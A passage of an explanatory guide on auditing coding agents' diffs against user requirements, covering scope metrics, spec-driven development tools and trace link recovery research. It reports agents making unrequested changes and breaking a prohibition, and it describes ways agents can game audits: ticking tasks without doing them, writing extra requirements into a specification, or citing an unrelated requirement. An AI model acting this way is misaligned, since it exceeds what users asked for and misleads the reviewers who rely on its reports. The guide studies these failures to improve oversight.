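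Tests and documentation that nobody asked for should be reported separately from other unrequested changes, so that readers who want them don't have to count them as faults. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. If they had counted those edits as unneeded, their overall score would mostly have reflected how many tests each model writes. Many of the tests were useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the finished code, the tests that agents had added caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files.

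Counting blocks also doesn't measure how much damage each one does. The patch that failed in *Adversarial Review* was only eight lines longer than the one that passed.

Weighting blocks by severity doesn't let a reader tell a serious violation from scattered whitespace changes. If the reviewer gives the prohibited rename a weight of 3, the delimiter setting 2, the reformatting 1, and each justified block 1, weighted precision is 5/11, or 0.45. The export gets the same unweighted score when the reformatting spans four blocks. The weights are also arbitrary, and raising the rename's weight to 10 lowers the score to 0.28.

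Averaging severity also hides serious cases. Lim and Neo had a language model rate, on scales from 1 to 10, how far agents exceeded what the user asked for and how serious the consequences were. The three models averaged 1.53, 1.50 and 1.38. About seven in ten sessions scored 1, the minimum, so the highest-scoring model's remaining sessions averaged about 2.8. Each model took part in 300 audits, so one session scoring 10 instead of 1 would raise a model's average by 0.03, the difference between the two highest averages.

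A list of the unrequested changes, worst first, is more useful than either kind of average. For a benchmark with too many changes to list, the equivalent is the number of sessions above a stated severity.

### Averaging over many tasks

Macro and micro averages can give different results. A macro average computes the score for each task and then takes the mean, so every task counts equally. A micro average pools the counts from all tasks before computing the score, so larger tasks have more influence. The choice of average accounts for the gap between 11% and 26% in Goel and colleagues' figures for unneeded code.

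*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports both, along with the counts behind them. In a pilot of 40 tasks, it tested whether agents choose the right things to edit when they have explicit information about the role of each part of the project:

| | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.440 | 0.682 |
| Micro F1 | 0.438 | 0.726 |
| Expected edits omitted | 62 | 34 |
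| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, but the paper's counts allow each to be calculated separately. The counts imply 108 expected edits, of which the agent made 46 without the information and 74 with it, so pooled recall rose from 43% to 69%. Pooled precision rose from 45% to 77%. The information reduced both missed edits and overreach, but it helped more with overreach. Even with the information, fewer than half of the patches were acceptable.

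An average can also combine perfect results with complete misses. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict which files a task will require them to change. Alongside average F1, it reports how often a model named exactly the right files and how often it named none of them. On one project, for one type of prompt, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a map of the code's structure raised its average F1 from 0.43 to 0.55 and the share of tasks where it named exactly the right files from 10% to 30%. The second improvement matters more to someone who wants to accept an agent's work without correcting it.

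### When graders disagree

The scores also depend on who does the tracing. In the CSV example, one reviewer might decide that the route is not a supporting change, which would give a scope precision of 4/8. Another might accept the delimiter setting as part of a sensible export, which would give 6/8. With only eight blocks, one disputed link changes the score by 0.125.

How well graders agree depends heavily on the question. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, two automatic graders reached the same verdict on 94.8% of 748 runs (kappa 0.84). Zhu and colleagues asked five language models to label the kinds of excess editing in 500 repairs. The models agreed closely on whether a repair added a feature (kappa 0.90), but much less on whether it changed the function's outputs or side effects (kappa 0.40). This suggests that graders in an audit will agree about the delimiter setting but disagree about a change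 that quietly alters behaviour, which may matter more.

A second reviewer should therefore trace at least a sample of the work independently. The two reviewers should record any links they disagree on, and report the score as a range if they can't resolve the disagreements.

### What to report

For a single task, the counts and the names of the failures fit in a few lines:

| Item | CSV export |
|---|---|
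| Requirements fulfilled | 4 of 5; no message for long reports (R4) |
| Prohibitions broken | 1 of 1; renamed variable in the PDF code (H6) |
| Change units that trace to a requirement | 5 of 8 hunks; 4 directly, 1 as a supporting change |
| Unrequested changes, worst first | H6, delimiter setting (H7), reformatting (H8) |
| Tests and documentation | 1 test, requested |
| Actions outside the diff | Command log not checked |
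| Graders | One reviewer |

A benchmark report should also state whether the standard was a reference change, a set of patterns, the instruction or a removal test, and give the score of a human patch under the same rules. It should state whether the averages are macro or micro, and whether they include failed tasks and empty patches. Finally, it should give the share of tasks in which the agent fulfilled every requirement, broke no prohibition and added nothing unrequested, which would exclude the CSV export, with its F1 of 0.70.

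## Recording links during the work: spec-driven development and requirement identifiers

In the CSV example, the reviewer reconstructed every trace link after the agent had finished. Recording links during the work is easier, because whoever writes a piece of code has just read what it is for. Spec-driven development provides documents for recording these links. Developers can also reference requirements in the code, so that the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) fails if a reference points to a requirement that no longer exists.

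### From specification to finished change

In spec-driven development, an agent follows a written specification, a plan and a task list instead of the chat alone. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories on GitHub, almost all of them first saved in 2025 or later. Spec Kit from GitHub, Kiro from Amazon and OpenSpec from Fission AI are the tools that developers have adopted most. All three keep their documents as text files in the project, though they divide the work differently:

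| Stage | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Specification for each numbered feature | Requirements document for each feature | Proposal and specification for each change |
| Plan | Plan | Design document | Design document |
| Tasks | Task list | Task list | Task list |
| After the work | The team decides whether to keep the specification current | The team updates the feature's requirements | The tool merges the change into a lasting specification and archives the documents |

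The specification describes what the software should do and how to judge the result. It can contain user stories, acceptance criteria, edge cases and a list of what is out of scope. For an audit, each requirement and each prohibition should get its identifier here.

The plan describes how to build it, including the components, the interfaces between them and the reasons for choosing one design over another. A planner who writes "the button needs a route (R1)" has already justified the supporting change H5.

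The task list breaks the plan into steps that the agent ticks off. If each task lists the identifiers of the requirements it serves and the files it will change, the reviewer can trace a requirement from the specification to a file. OpenSpec's task lists name files directly. Agarwal and colleagues extracted 435,401 of these file references and recorded whether the task was ticked and whether the file existed. If a task was ticked but its file never appeared, the work may not have been done.

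While it works, the agent can copy a requirement's identifier into a commit message, a test name or the code. If the identifier appears only in the task list, the reviewer knows which files to look at but not which lines implement the requirement.

The last stage is to check the finished work against the documents. OpenSpec has a command for this, and one person interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues got requirements traceability from Kiro. According to *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), Spec Kit has an analysis step that reports problems by category and severity without changing any files. Comparing the work with the specification will find missing requirements, but to find unrequested changes, someone must also go through the diff and ask which requirement each change serves.

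Most of the links these tools leave are too coarse for the backward trace. Agarwal and colleagues collected 2.4 million references from specifications and the files around them to code, pull requests, issues and other documents. About half came from OpenSpec's task lists, and fewer than 1% from the text of the specifications. The index attaches each reference to a whole specification, so a reviewer still has to work out which of its requirements explains a changed file.

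### The CSV export as a specification and task list

A specification for the CSV export could be this short:

| Requirement | Accepted when |
|---|---|
| R1. The report page must have a button that exports the report as CSV | Clicking the button downloads a CSV file |
| R2. Dates must follow the page's format | The dates in the file match those on the page |
| R3. The file must contain at most 10,000 rows | A report of 10,001 rows gives a file of 10,000 |
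| R4. The user must see a message if the report is longer | The same export shows the message |
| R5. The export must have an automated test | The test runs the export and passes |
| N1. The code for the PDF export must not change | The diff contains no change to that code |

The plan would add that the button needs a route and that a new export module will produce the file. Suppose the agent then writes these tasks:

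- T1. Write a function that produces the file and stops at 10,000 rows. Serves R1 and R3; changes the export module.
- T2. Write dates in the page's format. Serves R2; changes the export module.
- T3. Add the button and register its route. Serves R1; changes the report page and the list of routes.
- T4. Write a test of the export. Serves R5; changes the test folder.

No task serves R4. A coverage check, which looks for requirements without a task, would report this before the agent has written any code, when adding the message takes only one more line in the list. It would also report N1, because a prohibition on changing the PDF export doesn't need a task. The check therefore has to list prohibitions separately, or reviewers will get used to ignoring its warnings.

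To look for unrequested changes, the reviewer can compare the files in the diff with the files that the tasks name. Abdo and Brom's workflow makes this comparison after each block of tasks. For the eight blocks in the example, the documents would expose some of the failures and miss others:

| Failure | How the documents expose it | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Missing message (R4) | No task serves R4 | T1 claims to serve R4, but the agent ticks it without writing the message |
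| Renamed PDF variable (H6) | No task names the PDF code | A task names that code for some other reason |
| Delimiter setting (H7) | No task names the settings file | The agent puts the setting in the export module, which T1 lets it change |
| Reformatting (H8) | No task names the file | The reformatted file is one that a task names |

The agent might also add the setting to the specification itself, as a seventh entry that reads "users can choose the delimiter", and then write a task and code for it. Both traces would pass, because the task and code agree with the specification.

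This is a realistic danger. Agents drafted the specifications for nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed. Most of those who used the tools but had not built one read the drafts only in part or left the review to other agents. Before approving a specification, the user should trace each entry back to the original request. For the CSV export, that means comparing six or seven entries with the request's four sentences.

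The documents also won't reveal a requirement that the user never mentioned, or a command that the agent ran outside the project.

### Evidence from practice

Agarwal and colleagues combined their 21 interviews with 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and an analysis of 266 repositories. They chose repositories with at least ten stars and ten commits to specification files, which excludes most experiments and homework. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files, so the results provide little evidence about other tools.

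Most developers in the study wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories describe new features. An auditor who relies on specifications will therefore often have none for a hotfix, although a hurried fix can change behaviour as much as a planned feature.

Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate the effect of specifications from improvements in the models over the same period. A team that compared spec-driven development with direct prompting reported on Reddit that it could not prove the code was better. Agents also continued to depart from their instructions even when they had a specification. One interviewee described an agent that went "off the rails" and did things it had not been asked to do.

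Nearly all participants checked the code with tests that agents had written. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect all three. In the CSV example, an agent that reads "10,000 rows" as a limit on each page of the report could write that limit into the specification, implement it and write tests that pass. Most of the participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. The researchers can't show that this prevented any defects, but reading six acceptance criteria is a precaution that takes little effort.

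In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) assessed specifications by scoring the documents of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, from 0 (little or no evidence) to 3 (consistent evidence throughout). They took seven qualities from the requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 and adapted the other three to specifications, plans and tasks. The "singular" quality corresponds to the rule for dividing an instruction. A repository scores 3 if every requirement states a single capability or constraint, and 0 if requirements frequently bundle several together.

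"Scope discipline", another of the ten, concerns whether the authors keep requirements separate from implementation decisions. It is easy to misread in an audit, because a repository could get full marks for it even if its agent adds a feature nobody requested.

The researchers then studied the highest-scoring documents for each quality and derived 40 practices for writing specifications. One practitioner's team, for example, writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. A majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed endorsed every practice.

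Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of repositories with the best specifications and 20.4% in the third with the worst. The specifications may not have caused this difference. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may test and review more. Committing many changes to specifications also lowers the percentage, because those commits aren't bug fixes. The results for the density of bugs and vulnerabilities were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues treat all of these associations as hypotheses for further study.

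Abdo and Brom's review of earlier work includes two smaller pieces of evidence. De Macedo compared six frameworks along six dimensions and found that none covered all of them strongly. Developers seem to have noticed these gaps, because almost none of the people whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed used a tool as published. They added their own steps, conventions and company rules.

Abenhaim followed one refactoring in a production codebase with 717,725 lines of TypeScript. The agent wrote a specification, then checked it against the existing code and revised it in 14 cycles. It then implemented the refactoring and checked the result against the frozen specification in another 17 cycles. Over these 31 cycles, it fixed 201 defects before a human ran the program.

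Repeated checks against a specification can find many mistakes; in this case they found 201 defects. But 14 of the 31 passes took place before the code was written, so some of those defects were probably errors in the specification. This is also a single case with no comparison, so nobody knows how many defects the agent would have made or found without the specification. No human reviewed the generated code.

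Much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Agarwal and colleagues write that claims of better quality and faster delivery come mainly from tool documentation and other advocates, whose evaluations rarely go beyond their own projects. Eight of their 21 interviewees had built and released a tool, although the study reports separately where tool makers and users disagreed. Abdo and Brom analysed only features they had run themselves. One large study covers 88,052 pull requests, but it identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue or structured requirements in the description, so it doesn't test tools like Spec Kit. The other studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite are small, and one covers a course with 14 students.

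### Specifications that contain implementation and go stale

Critics have long complained that specifications mix what the software should do with how to build it, and that they become wrong as soon as somebody changes the code. Both complaints still apply when an agent reads the specification.

Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label a sample of 1,000 documents from the 266 repositories. From the labels, they estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail, and that it fills at least a section in 58.2% of specifications. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to leave such detail out.

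Implementation detail in a specification distorts an audit in both directions. If the specification for the CSV export names a particular library, an agent that uses another one has technically missed a requirement, even if the file is identical. If it mentions a "delimiter helper", the reviewer can trace the unrequested setting to that mention. The reviewer can avoid both problems by giving identifiers only to what the user asked for, including any library the user insisted on, and treating the rest as part of the plan.

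Some developers included the detail where they expected the agent to make mistakes. Others described internal interfaces and company conventions that the agent could not have guessed. Finishing the requirements before starting on the design may also be unrealistic, because people often discover what they want while building it. And many authors simply fill in the sections that a tool's template supplies.

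Going stale is the more serious problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe a specification that sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes, while the code allows 60. The code is wrong if the agent wrote 60 by mistake, but the specification is wrong if somebody later decided on 60 and forgot to update it. An automatic check can report the disagreement, but a person has to find out which number the team wants.

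Some developers respond by deleting the specification once the work is finished. This does little harm to an audit of a single task, provided the reviewer finishes before the specification is deleted. But someone who wonders a year later why the export stops at 10,000 rows will not find the reason. Other developers keep each change's specification as a historical record, or maintain one specification that describes the current system.

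The OpenSpec repositories in the sample contain 19,067 archived change specifications and 6,644 current ones, so an agent searching the project could easily find a superseded requirement and follow it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend putting current requirements where agents will read them and keeping the history available to people.

Their repository data don't show how often specifications are out of date. In the sample, 81.5% of specification files have only one recorded commit, but some of these histories may be incomplete, because OpenSpec moves a file when it archives a change and the researchers' histories do not follow moved files. A specification also needs no revision if the behaviour it describes has stayed the same.

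### References that the build checks

A document can go stale because nothing happens when it disagrees with the code. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes putting the requirements into the code in a form that the compiler can check. The compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run, stops if the code refers to a name that doesn't exist.

The system reads the current requirements, including drafts, from wherever the team manages them and generates a small piece of code for each. The paper calls this code a "Traceable". It has a fixed name and includes the requirement's title, status and version. Developers do not edit it. In the CSV export, the function in H1 would contain the line `trace(R3)`, and a test of the row limit would contain `verifiesRequirement(R3)`. A misspelt identifier in either line stops the build, whereas one in an ordinary comment goes unnoticed.

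The system can then list the references to each requirement. For the CSV export, R4 would have none in the code or tests, so the reviewer would see that nobody had recorded any work on the message. N1 would also have none, which is expected for a prohibition.

If the user withdraws a requirement such as R3, the row limit, the system first marks it as deprecated, and developers see a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the system deletes the element for R3, and the build fails until somebody deals with every reference. This helps with a backward trace because it leads the team to code that has lost its justification. But a developer or an agent in a hurry can get the build working again by deleting the references and leaving the row limit in place.

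A requirement that changes is harder to handle than one that is deleted. If the user lowers the limit from 10,000 rows to 5,000, R3 keeps its name, so the build succeeds even though the code still stops at 10,000. To catch this, the system compares the date of the requirement's last edit with the date of the last commit to the code that refers to it. If the edit is more recent, the system reports that the code may be out of date.

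Unrelated edits can easily make this comparison miss an error. If the agent reformats the export code the next day, the code becomes newer than the requirement and the warning disappears, although the limit is still wrong. Schlathölter also proposes the reverse comparison, which reports code that changed after its requirement. Taken literally, that would flag almost every requirement, because people normally write the requirement before the code.

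jamb's *Traceability Requirements*, the documentation of a tool for makers of medical software, describes a safer method. When somebody links one requirement to a more general one, the tool stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the general requirement's content. If that content changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the tool marks the link as suspect. The mark stays until the team has reviewed the dependent requirement and confirmed the link again, so reformatting some code does not remove it. jamb also reports requirements that lack a parent and links to requirements that no longer exist.

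### What a valid reference proves

A reference that passes the build proves that the requirement exists and that the code refers to it but, as Schlathölter acknowledges, not that the code meets the requirement. An agent could write `trace(R3)` in a function with no row limit.

The paper is less consistent about missing references. One passage claims that code without a valid reference fails to build, whatever its origin. Another admits that the system can't tell when a developer implements a requirement without adding one. The admission is correct, because a compiler rejects names that don't exist but accepts code that mentions no requirement. Applied to the CSV export, the method would give these results:

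| Situation | Does the build succeed? | What else could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the message (R4) | Yes | The list of references shows none for R4 |
| The delimiter setting cites no requirement | Yes | Reading the diff |
| The delimiter setting cites R1 | Yes | Comparing the setting with the wording of R1 |
| The export cites R3 but writes 12,000 rows | Yes | Testing the row limit |
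| The code cites a requirement that the team deleted | No | |

So the method helps more with a forward trace than with a backward one. A team could require every new function to cite a requirement, but an agent could satisfy that rule by citing R1 for the delimiter setting. That may be worse than no citation, because a reviewer would investigate an empty column but might skip one with a mark in it. It is safer to let the agent write "no requirement" and have a person review those entries first.

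Schlathölter suggests that a language model could judge whether each piece of code plausibly serves the requirement it cites. This is easier than searching a whole project for possible links, though the paper does not test it.

The paper also contains no measurements. Its only evidence of use is the author's own tool, Ariadne, which generates elements for Java, C and C++ and traces its own requirements. In languages where names aren't checked before the program runs, a team would need an extra tool to get the same protection.

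### Checking the links while agents write the code

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses trace links to show agents what they have left out. It divides the work among five language-model agents, which refine the requirements, design the software, write the code, test it and maintain the links. The input is a use case, a structured description of how somebody uses a system, with the steps in order and the conditions that must hold before and after.

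The agent that maintains the links builds a graph in two stages. A language model first matches each condition and step of the use case with the parts of the design that cover it. A program then parses the code to check whether it implements those parts. A requirement with no matching design, or a design element with no matching code, is a missing link. The agent reports missing links to the designer or the developer, which try to fill the gaps in up to three rounds.

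In an example from a tourism system, the use case requires the agency to be logged in before it edits a cultural site. ChatDev, an earlier multi-agent system, wrote code that followed the main steps but omitted the login condition.

Chen and colleagues tested TraceDev on 125 use cases, 58 from the tourism system (eTour) and 67 from an education system (SMOS). A language model wrote test cases from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept those that the original code passed. These are the shares of test cases that each system's code passed:

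| Use cases and model | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| SMOS, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.8% | 24.7% | 12.9% |
| eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.8% | 16.8% | 16.0% |

Some of the improvement comes from other differences in how TraceDev refines requirements, designs the software and runs tests. The researchers therefore removed one agent at a time on the eTour use cases with DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the agent that maintains the links, the share of functions that a language model judged present in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, the lowest of any variant. Without the testing agent, the share of test cases passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, also the lowest. The links mostly helped the system notice missing functions, but it had to run the code to get those functions to work.

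Both models and the two systems in the comparison are now old. A current coding agent may leave fewer gaps for the graph to detect.

TraceDev checks for requirements without a design and designs without code, but it doesn't trace backward to find code without a requirement. It also treats each code file as one unit, so it would miss an unrequested delimiter setting inside a justified file. On the eTour use cases with Gemini-2.5-Flash, TraceDev produced an average of 12.4 files and 409 lines of code, compared with ChatDev's 4.8 files and 308 lines. Chen and colleagues interpret the larger size as a sign of more complete software. Given the test results, some of the additional code surely does make the software more complete, but their evaluation doesn't show how much of it serves a requirement.

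The links can also be wrong. The researchers accept an approximate graph and acknowledge that an incorrect link may cause agents to change code unnecessarily. They cap the number of repair rounds to limit the harm, but they evaluate only the finished code, so the accuracy of the links is unknown.

### Requirements that arrive over several rounds

TraceDev starts with a complete use case, but users often add requirements to software that an agent has already built. Each new request has to be linked to the right part of the existing code, and the agent has to make sure the software still meets earlier requirements.

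*RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,656 sessions from EvoCode-Bench, a benchmark of 26 tasks in which requirements arrive over 5 to 15 rounds. In failed rounds after the first, 55.2% of the agents' edits to source files were to files that a human solution did not change. In one case, an agent given a request about rollback behaviour rewrote a shared file that handled many commands and lost an existing validation command. In another, the agent added a field to a program's output but did not update the code that collects its values, so part of the field stayed empty.

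An agent can legitimately solve a problem in different files from a human, so the 55.2% does not measure how often agents overreach. It also covers only failed rounds, and agents may have edited different files just as often when they succeeded. But the rewritten file shows how an unrelated edit can break an earlier requirement while the agent is working on a new one.

Liu and colleagues' tool, RepoTrace, is designed to prevent this by showing the agent where to look before it changes anything. In each round, RepoTrace maps which files refer to one another and gives a language model the new request, a summary of this map and its records of earlier requests. The model lists the files and functions that probably need to change and the earlier code that the change might affect. RepoTrace adds this list to the user's request and keeps a record for the next round.

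Unlike the marks in a traceability matrix, these links are predictions. They record where a change for the requirement should probably go, and nobody has confirmed that the agent made it. A reviewer could still use them to order the backward trace, starting with edits to files the tool did not predict.

The benchmark counts a round as passed only if the software passes every test for the new requirement and for the earlier ones still in force. RepoTrace helped most of the models:

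| Model | Rounds passed without RepoTrace | With RepoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus-2 | 14.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.2% | 36.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9% | 11.4% |

Terminus-2 and Claude Code are the programs that let the model read files and run commands. Switching from one to the other helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than adding RepoTrace did.

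The clearest benefit was on tests of requirements from previous rounds, where the average pass rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus-2 rose from 57.1% to 89.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a 56.78% reduction in regression errors, but that is the relative increase in the pass rate. The failure rate fell by about 75%, from 42.9% to 10.5%, so the abstract understates the improvement.

There are only 26 tasks, so a few can change the other results considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus-2 completed every round of four tasks with RepoTrace and every round of one task without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of the additional information. That might explain why Qwen3.7-Max did not benefit, but four models are too few to establish it. The tests measure whether the software works, so a harmless feature that nobody requested would not lower any of these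 scores.

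## Recovering missing links automatically

Developers often postpone updating trace links when they change code, and coding agents rarely record which requirement a piece of code serves. When links are missing, a reviewer has to infer them from the requirements and the code. Researchers call this trace link recovery.

Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, give three reasons why recovering links automatically is hard. Requirements and code often use different words for the same thing. Several files may together implement one requirement. And nearly all pairs of a requirement and a file are unrelated, with true links making up roughly 1% to 5% of pairs in the usual benchmarks. A tool that never reported a link would classify at least 95% of those pairs correctly, so researchers measure link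 precision, the share of reported links that are correct, and link recall, the share of true links that the tool finds.

### From matching words to language models

The early tools compared words. A vector-space model counts the words in each requirement and each file, gives rare words more weight, and ranks the files by their similarity to the requirement. If the agent had written the message for long reports (R4) but called it a "toast", programmers' slang for a small pop-up notice, a tool that looks for "message" could miss it. Latent semantic indexing reduces this problem by treating words as related if they tend to occur in the same documents. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) reports that Hayes and colleagues tested both techniques as aids for human analysts, who reviewed the candidate links.

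Later tools used neural networks, which learn from examples to recognize when differently worded texts mean the same thing. *Code Gradients*, a 2024 research preview by North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, cites a network by Guo and colleagues that outperformed latent semantic indexing. It also cites Trace BERT, which linked issues to commits more accurately than the older retrieval models.

The current generation adds a large language model. LiSSA, which Fuchß and colleagues presented in 2025, works in five steps:

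1. It splits the requirements and the code into elements, such as single requirements and files.
2. It converts each element into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each requirement, it retrieves the code elements with the most similar embeddings.
4. It asks a language model whether each retrieved pair has a trace link.
5. It combines the answers into links at the level the user wants, for example whole files.

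Schlathölter cites a similar system, TVR, which validated links between stakeholder and system requirements for vehicles with 98.87% accuracy. Both kinds of requirements are written in prose, so the result may not carry over to links between requirements and code.

### The ceiling that retrieval sets

Banerjee and colleagues compared LiSSA with methods that read the whole project. They rebuilt LiSSA with GPT-5 as its language model and kept its original limit of 20 candidate files per requirement. The comparison used three Java projects with known links:

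| Dataset | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | True links | True links among LiSSA's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 (4.6%) | 248 (80.5%) |
| iTrust (health care) | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 (1.0%) | 152 (53.1%) |
| Dronology (drones) | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 (3.7%) | 176 (44.8%) |

The last column is the upper limit on link recall for any language model, because the model only evaluates files that retrieval returns. This limit averages 59.5% across the three datasets.

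One eTour use case shows how retrieval methods miss relevant files. When a tourist submits feedback about a site, the system checks that the tourist hasn't reviewed it before, checks the form, saves the vote and comment, and records the site as visited. The benchmark links this use case to six files, but existing retrieval methods find only two of them, both with wording close to the use case. One of the missing files manages the table of sites and never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. Another checks many kinds of data, and only 30 of its 281 lines concern visits.

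The limit of 20 candidates also causes true links to be missed. One Dronology requirement, that every waypoint have a longitude, latitude and altitude, links to 76 files. The limit excludes at least 56 of them, whatever their wording. This requirement accounts for 19% of the dataset's true links, so it has a large influence on the dataset's scores.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA raised its average link precision from 27.8% to 43.6% but lowered its link recall from 51.0% to 42.3%, because GPT-5 accepted fewer of the candidate links.

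### Reading the whole project

Current language models can take in much more text than earlier ones, so Banerjee and colleagues tried removing the retrieval step. Their simplest method, TRACER, gives GPT-5 one requirement and every code file, and asks which files have a trace link to that requirement. They tested it with a cautious prompt, which asks for the links with reasons, and a broad prompt, which also tells the model to maximise recall and "prefer false positives over false negatives".

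A second method, CORRECTOR, adds a critic that looks for false links in TRACER's answer and an author that revises the list. The third, DEBATER, works in three stages:

1. One debater names the files that should have a link to the requirement, and another names those that should not. Both give reasons.
2. They exchange lists. The first argues for files that the second rejected, and the second argues against files that the first proposed.
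3. A judge reads both sides and decides on the final links.

These are the average results, with each dataset counting equally:

| Method | Prompt | Link precision | Link recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (LiSSA with GPT-5) | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Single reader (TRACER) | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Single reader (TRACER) | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Critic and author (CORRECTOR) | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% |
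| Debate (DEBATER) | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% |
| Debate (DEBATER) | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% |

With the same prompt, the single reader matches retrieval on precision and finds more of the true links. With the broad prompt, its recall is well above the retrieval ceiling on all three datasets, but more than four in five of the links it reports are wrong. Debate removes some of those wrong links, but also some true ones.

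On the F2 score, which favours recall, the broad debate gets 49.5%, the broad single reader 46.3% and retrieval 41.5%. The cautious debate does slightly better, at 50.8%, but the researchers recommend the broad version because it finds more of the true links. (The paper's abstract gives the broad debate's leads over retrieval and the broad single reader as 7.5 and 2.7 percentage points, but its tables and conclusion give 8.0 and 3.2.)

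The debate is most useful for files that a feature needs but whose wording doesn't resemble the requirement. In one iTrust use case, a health worker views a lab procedure with the patient's and technician's names. The procedure's record stores only their ID numbers, so the program has to look up the names in other files. The cautious single reader found one of the six linked files. The cautious debate found three, including an authentication file that happens to contain a name lookup. The broad debate found a fourth, but the number of files reported rose from eight to sixteen. In an audit, changes to such files would be supporting changes, like the route that the export button calls (H5), so a tool that relies on similar wording will tend to flag them as overreach.

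The quality of the requirements and the code also affects the results. In iTrust, 97 of the 105 use cases examined describe only part of a feature, so the words needed to find a file may appear in a different use case. A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by writing each requirement so that it makes sense alone. For example, "The user sees a message if the report has more than 10,000 rows" is easier to trace than "with a message if it is longer".

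The single reader also relies on comments and file names. The eTour code was originally in Italian, and one mistranslated comment describes the opposite of what the code does. Such errors can mislead a model that uses comments as evidence, and so could inaccurate comments written by an agent.

All three projects are in Java, and the new methods ran only on a GPT-5 version from August 2025. Newer models may make fewer errors.

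### What the errors do to an audit

In a backward trace, a false link hides overreach by making an unrequested change appear to serve a requirement, while a missed link causes a false alarm about a requested change. In a forward trace, a false link can hide a requirement that the agent never fulfilled.

The eTour results allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. The estimate is arithmetic on the paper's counts, and Banerjee and colleagues did not test their methods in an audit. Of eTour's 6,728 pairs, 6,420 have no true link. Retrieval reported links for 145 of these, the broad single reader for 872 and the broad debate for 540. If f is this false-link rate and the instruction contains n requirements, an unrequested change gains at least one false link with probability

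1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. A requested change that serves only one requirement raises a false alarm if the tool misses its true link and reports no false one. With m as the share of true links missed, the probability is

m × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

For an instruction with five requirements, like the CSV export, the results are:

| Method and prompt | False links among unrelated pairs | Unrequested change looks justified | Requested change looks unjustified |
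|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious | 145/6,420 = 2.3% | 11% | 41% |
| Single reader, cautious | 148/6,420 = 2.3% | 11% | 35% |
| Single reader, broad | 872/6,420 = 13.6% | 52% | 7% |
| Debate, cautious | 240/6,420 = 3.7% | 17% | 25% |
| Debate, broad | 540/6,420 = 8.4% | 36% | 12% |

The CSV export has three unjustified blocks and five justified ones. At these rates, and treating each justified block as serving one requirement, retrieval would flag an average of 2.7 unjustified blocks and wrongly flag about two of the justified ones. The broad single reader would raise a false alarm in only about one audit in three, but it would flag an average of only 1.4 unjustified blocks. The reviewer would get a short, mostly correct list and couldn't tell from it that about half of the unjustified blocks were missing.

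False links also affect the forward trace, because the missing message (R4) could be linked wrongly to any of the eight blocks. The chance of at least one false link is about 17% with retrieval, 69% with the broad single reader and 50% with the broad debate.

The other datasets give lower rates, but the methods rank in the same order. At iTrust's rates, an unrequested change would look justified 5% of the time with retrieval, 28% with the broad single reader and 20% with the broad debate. At Dronology's rates, the figures are 5%, 48% and 25%.

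Rates for whole files may not apply to a small diff. Most files in a project have little to do with a given requirement, whereas all the blocks in a diff come from the same piece of work. The delimiter setting (H7) is much closer to "export the report as CSV" than a randomly chosen file is, which could make false links more common. But a block contains less unrelated code than a file, so there is less to confuse the model. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that links the setting to R1 may link it to R3 for the same reason.

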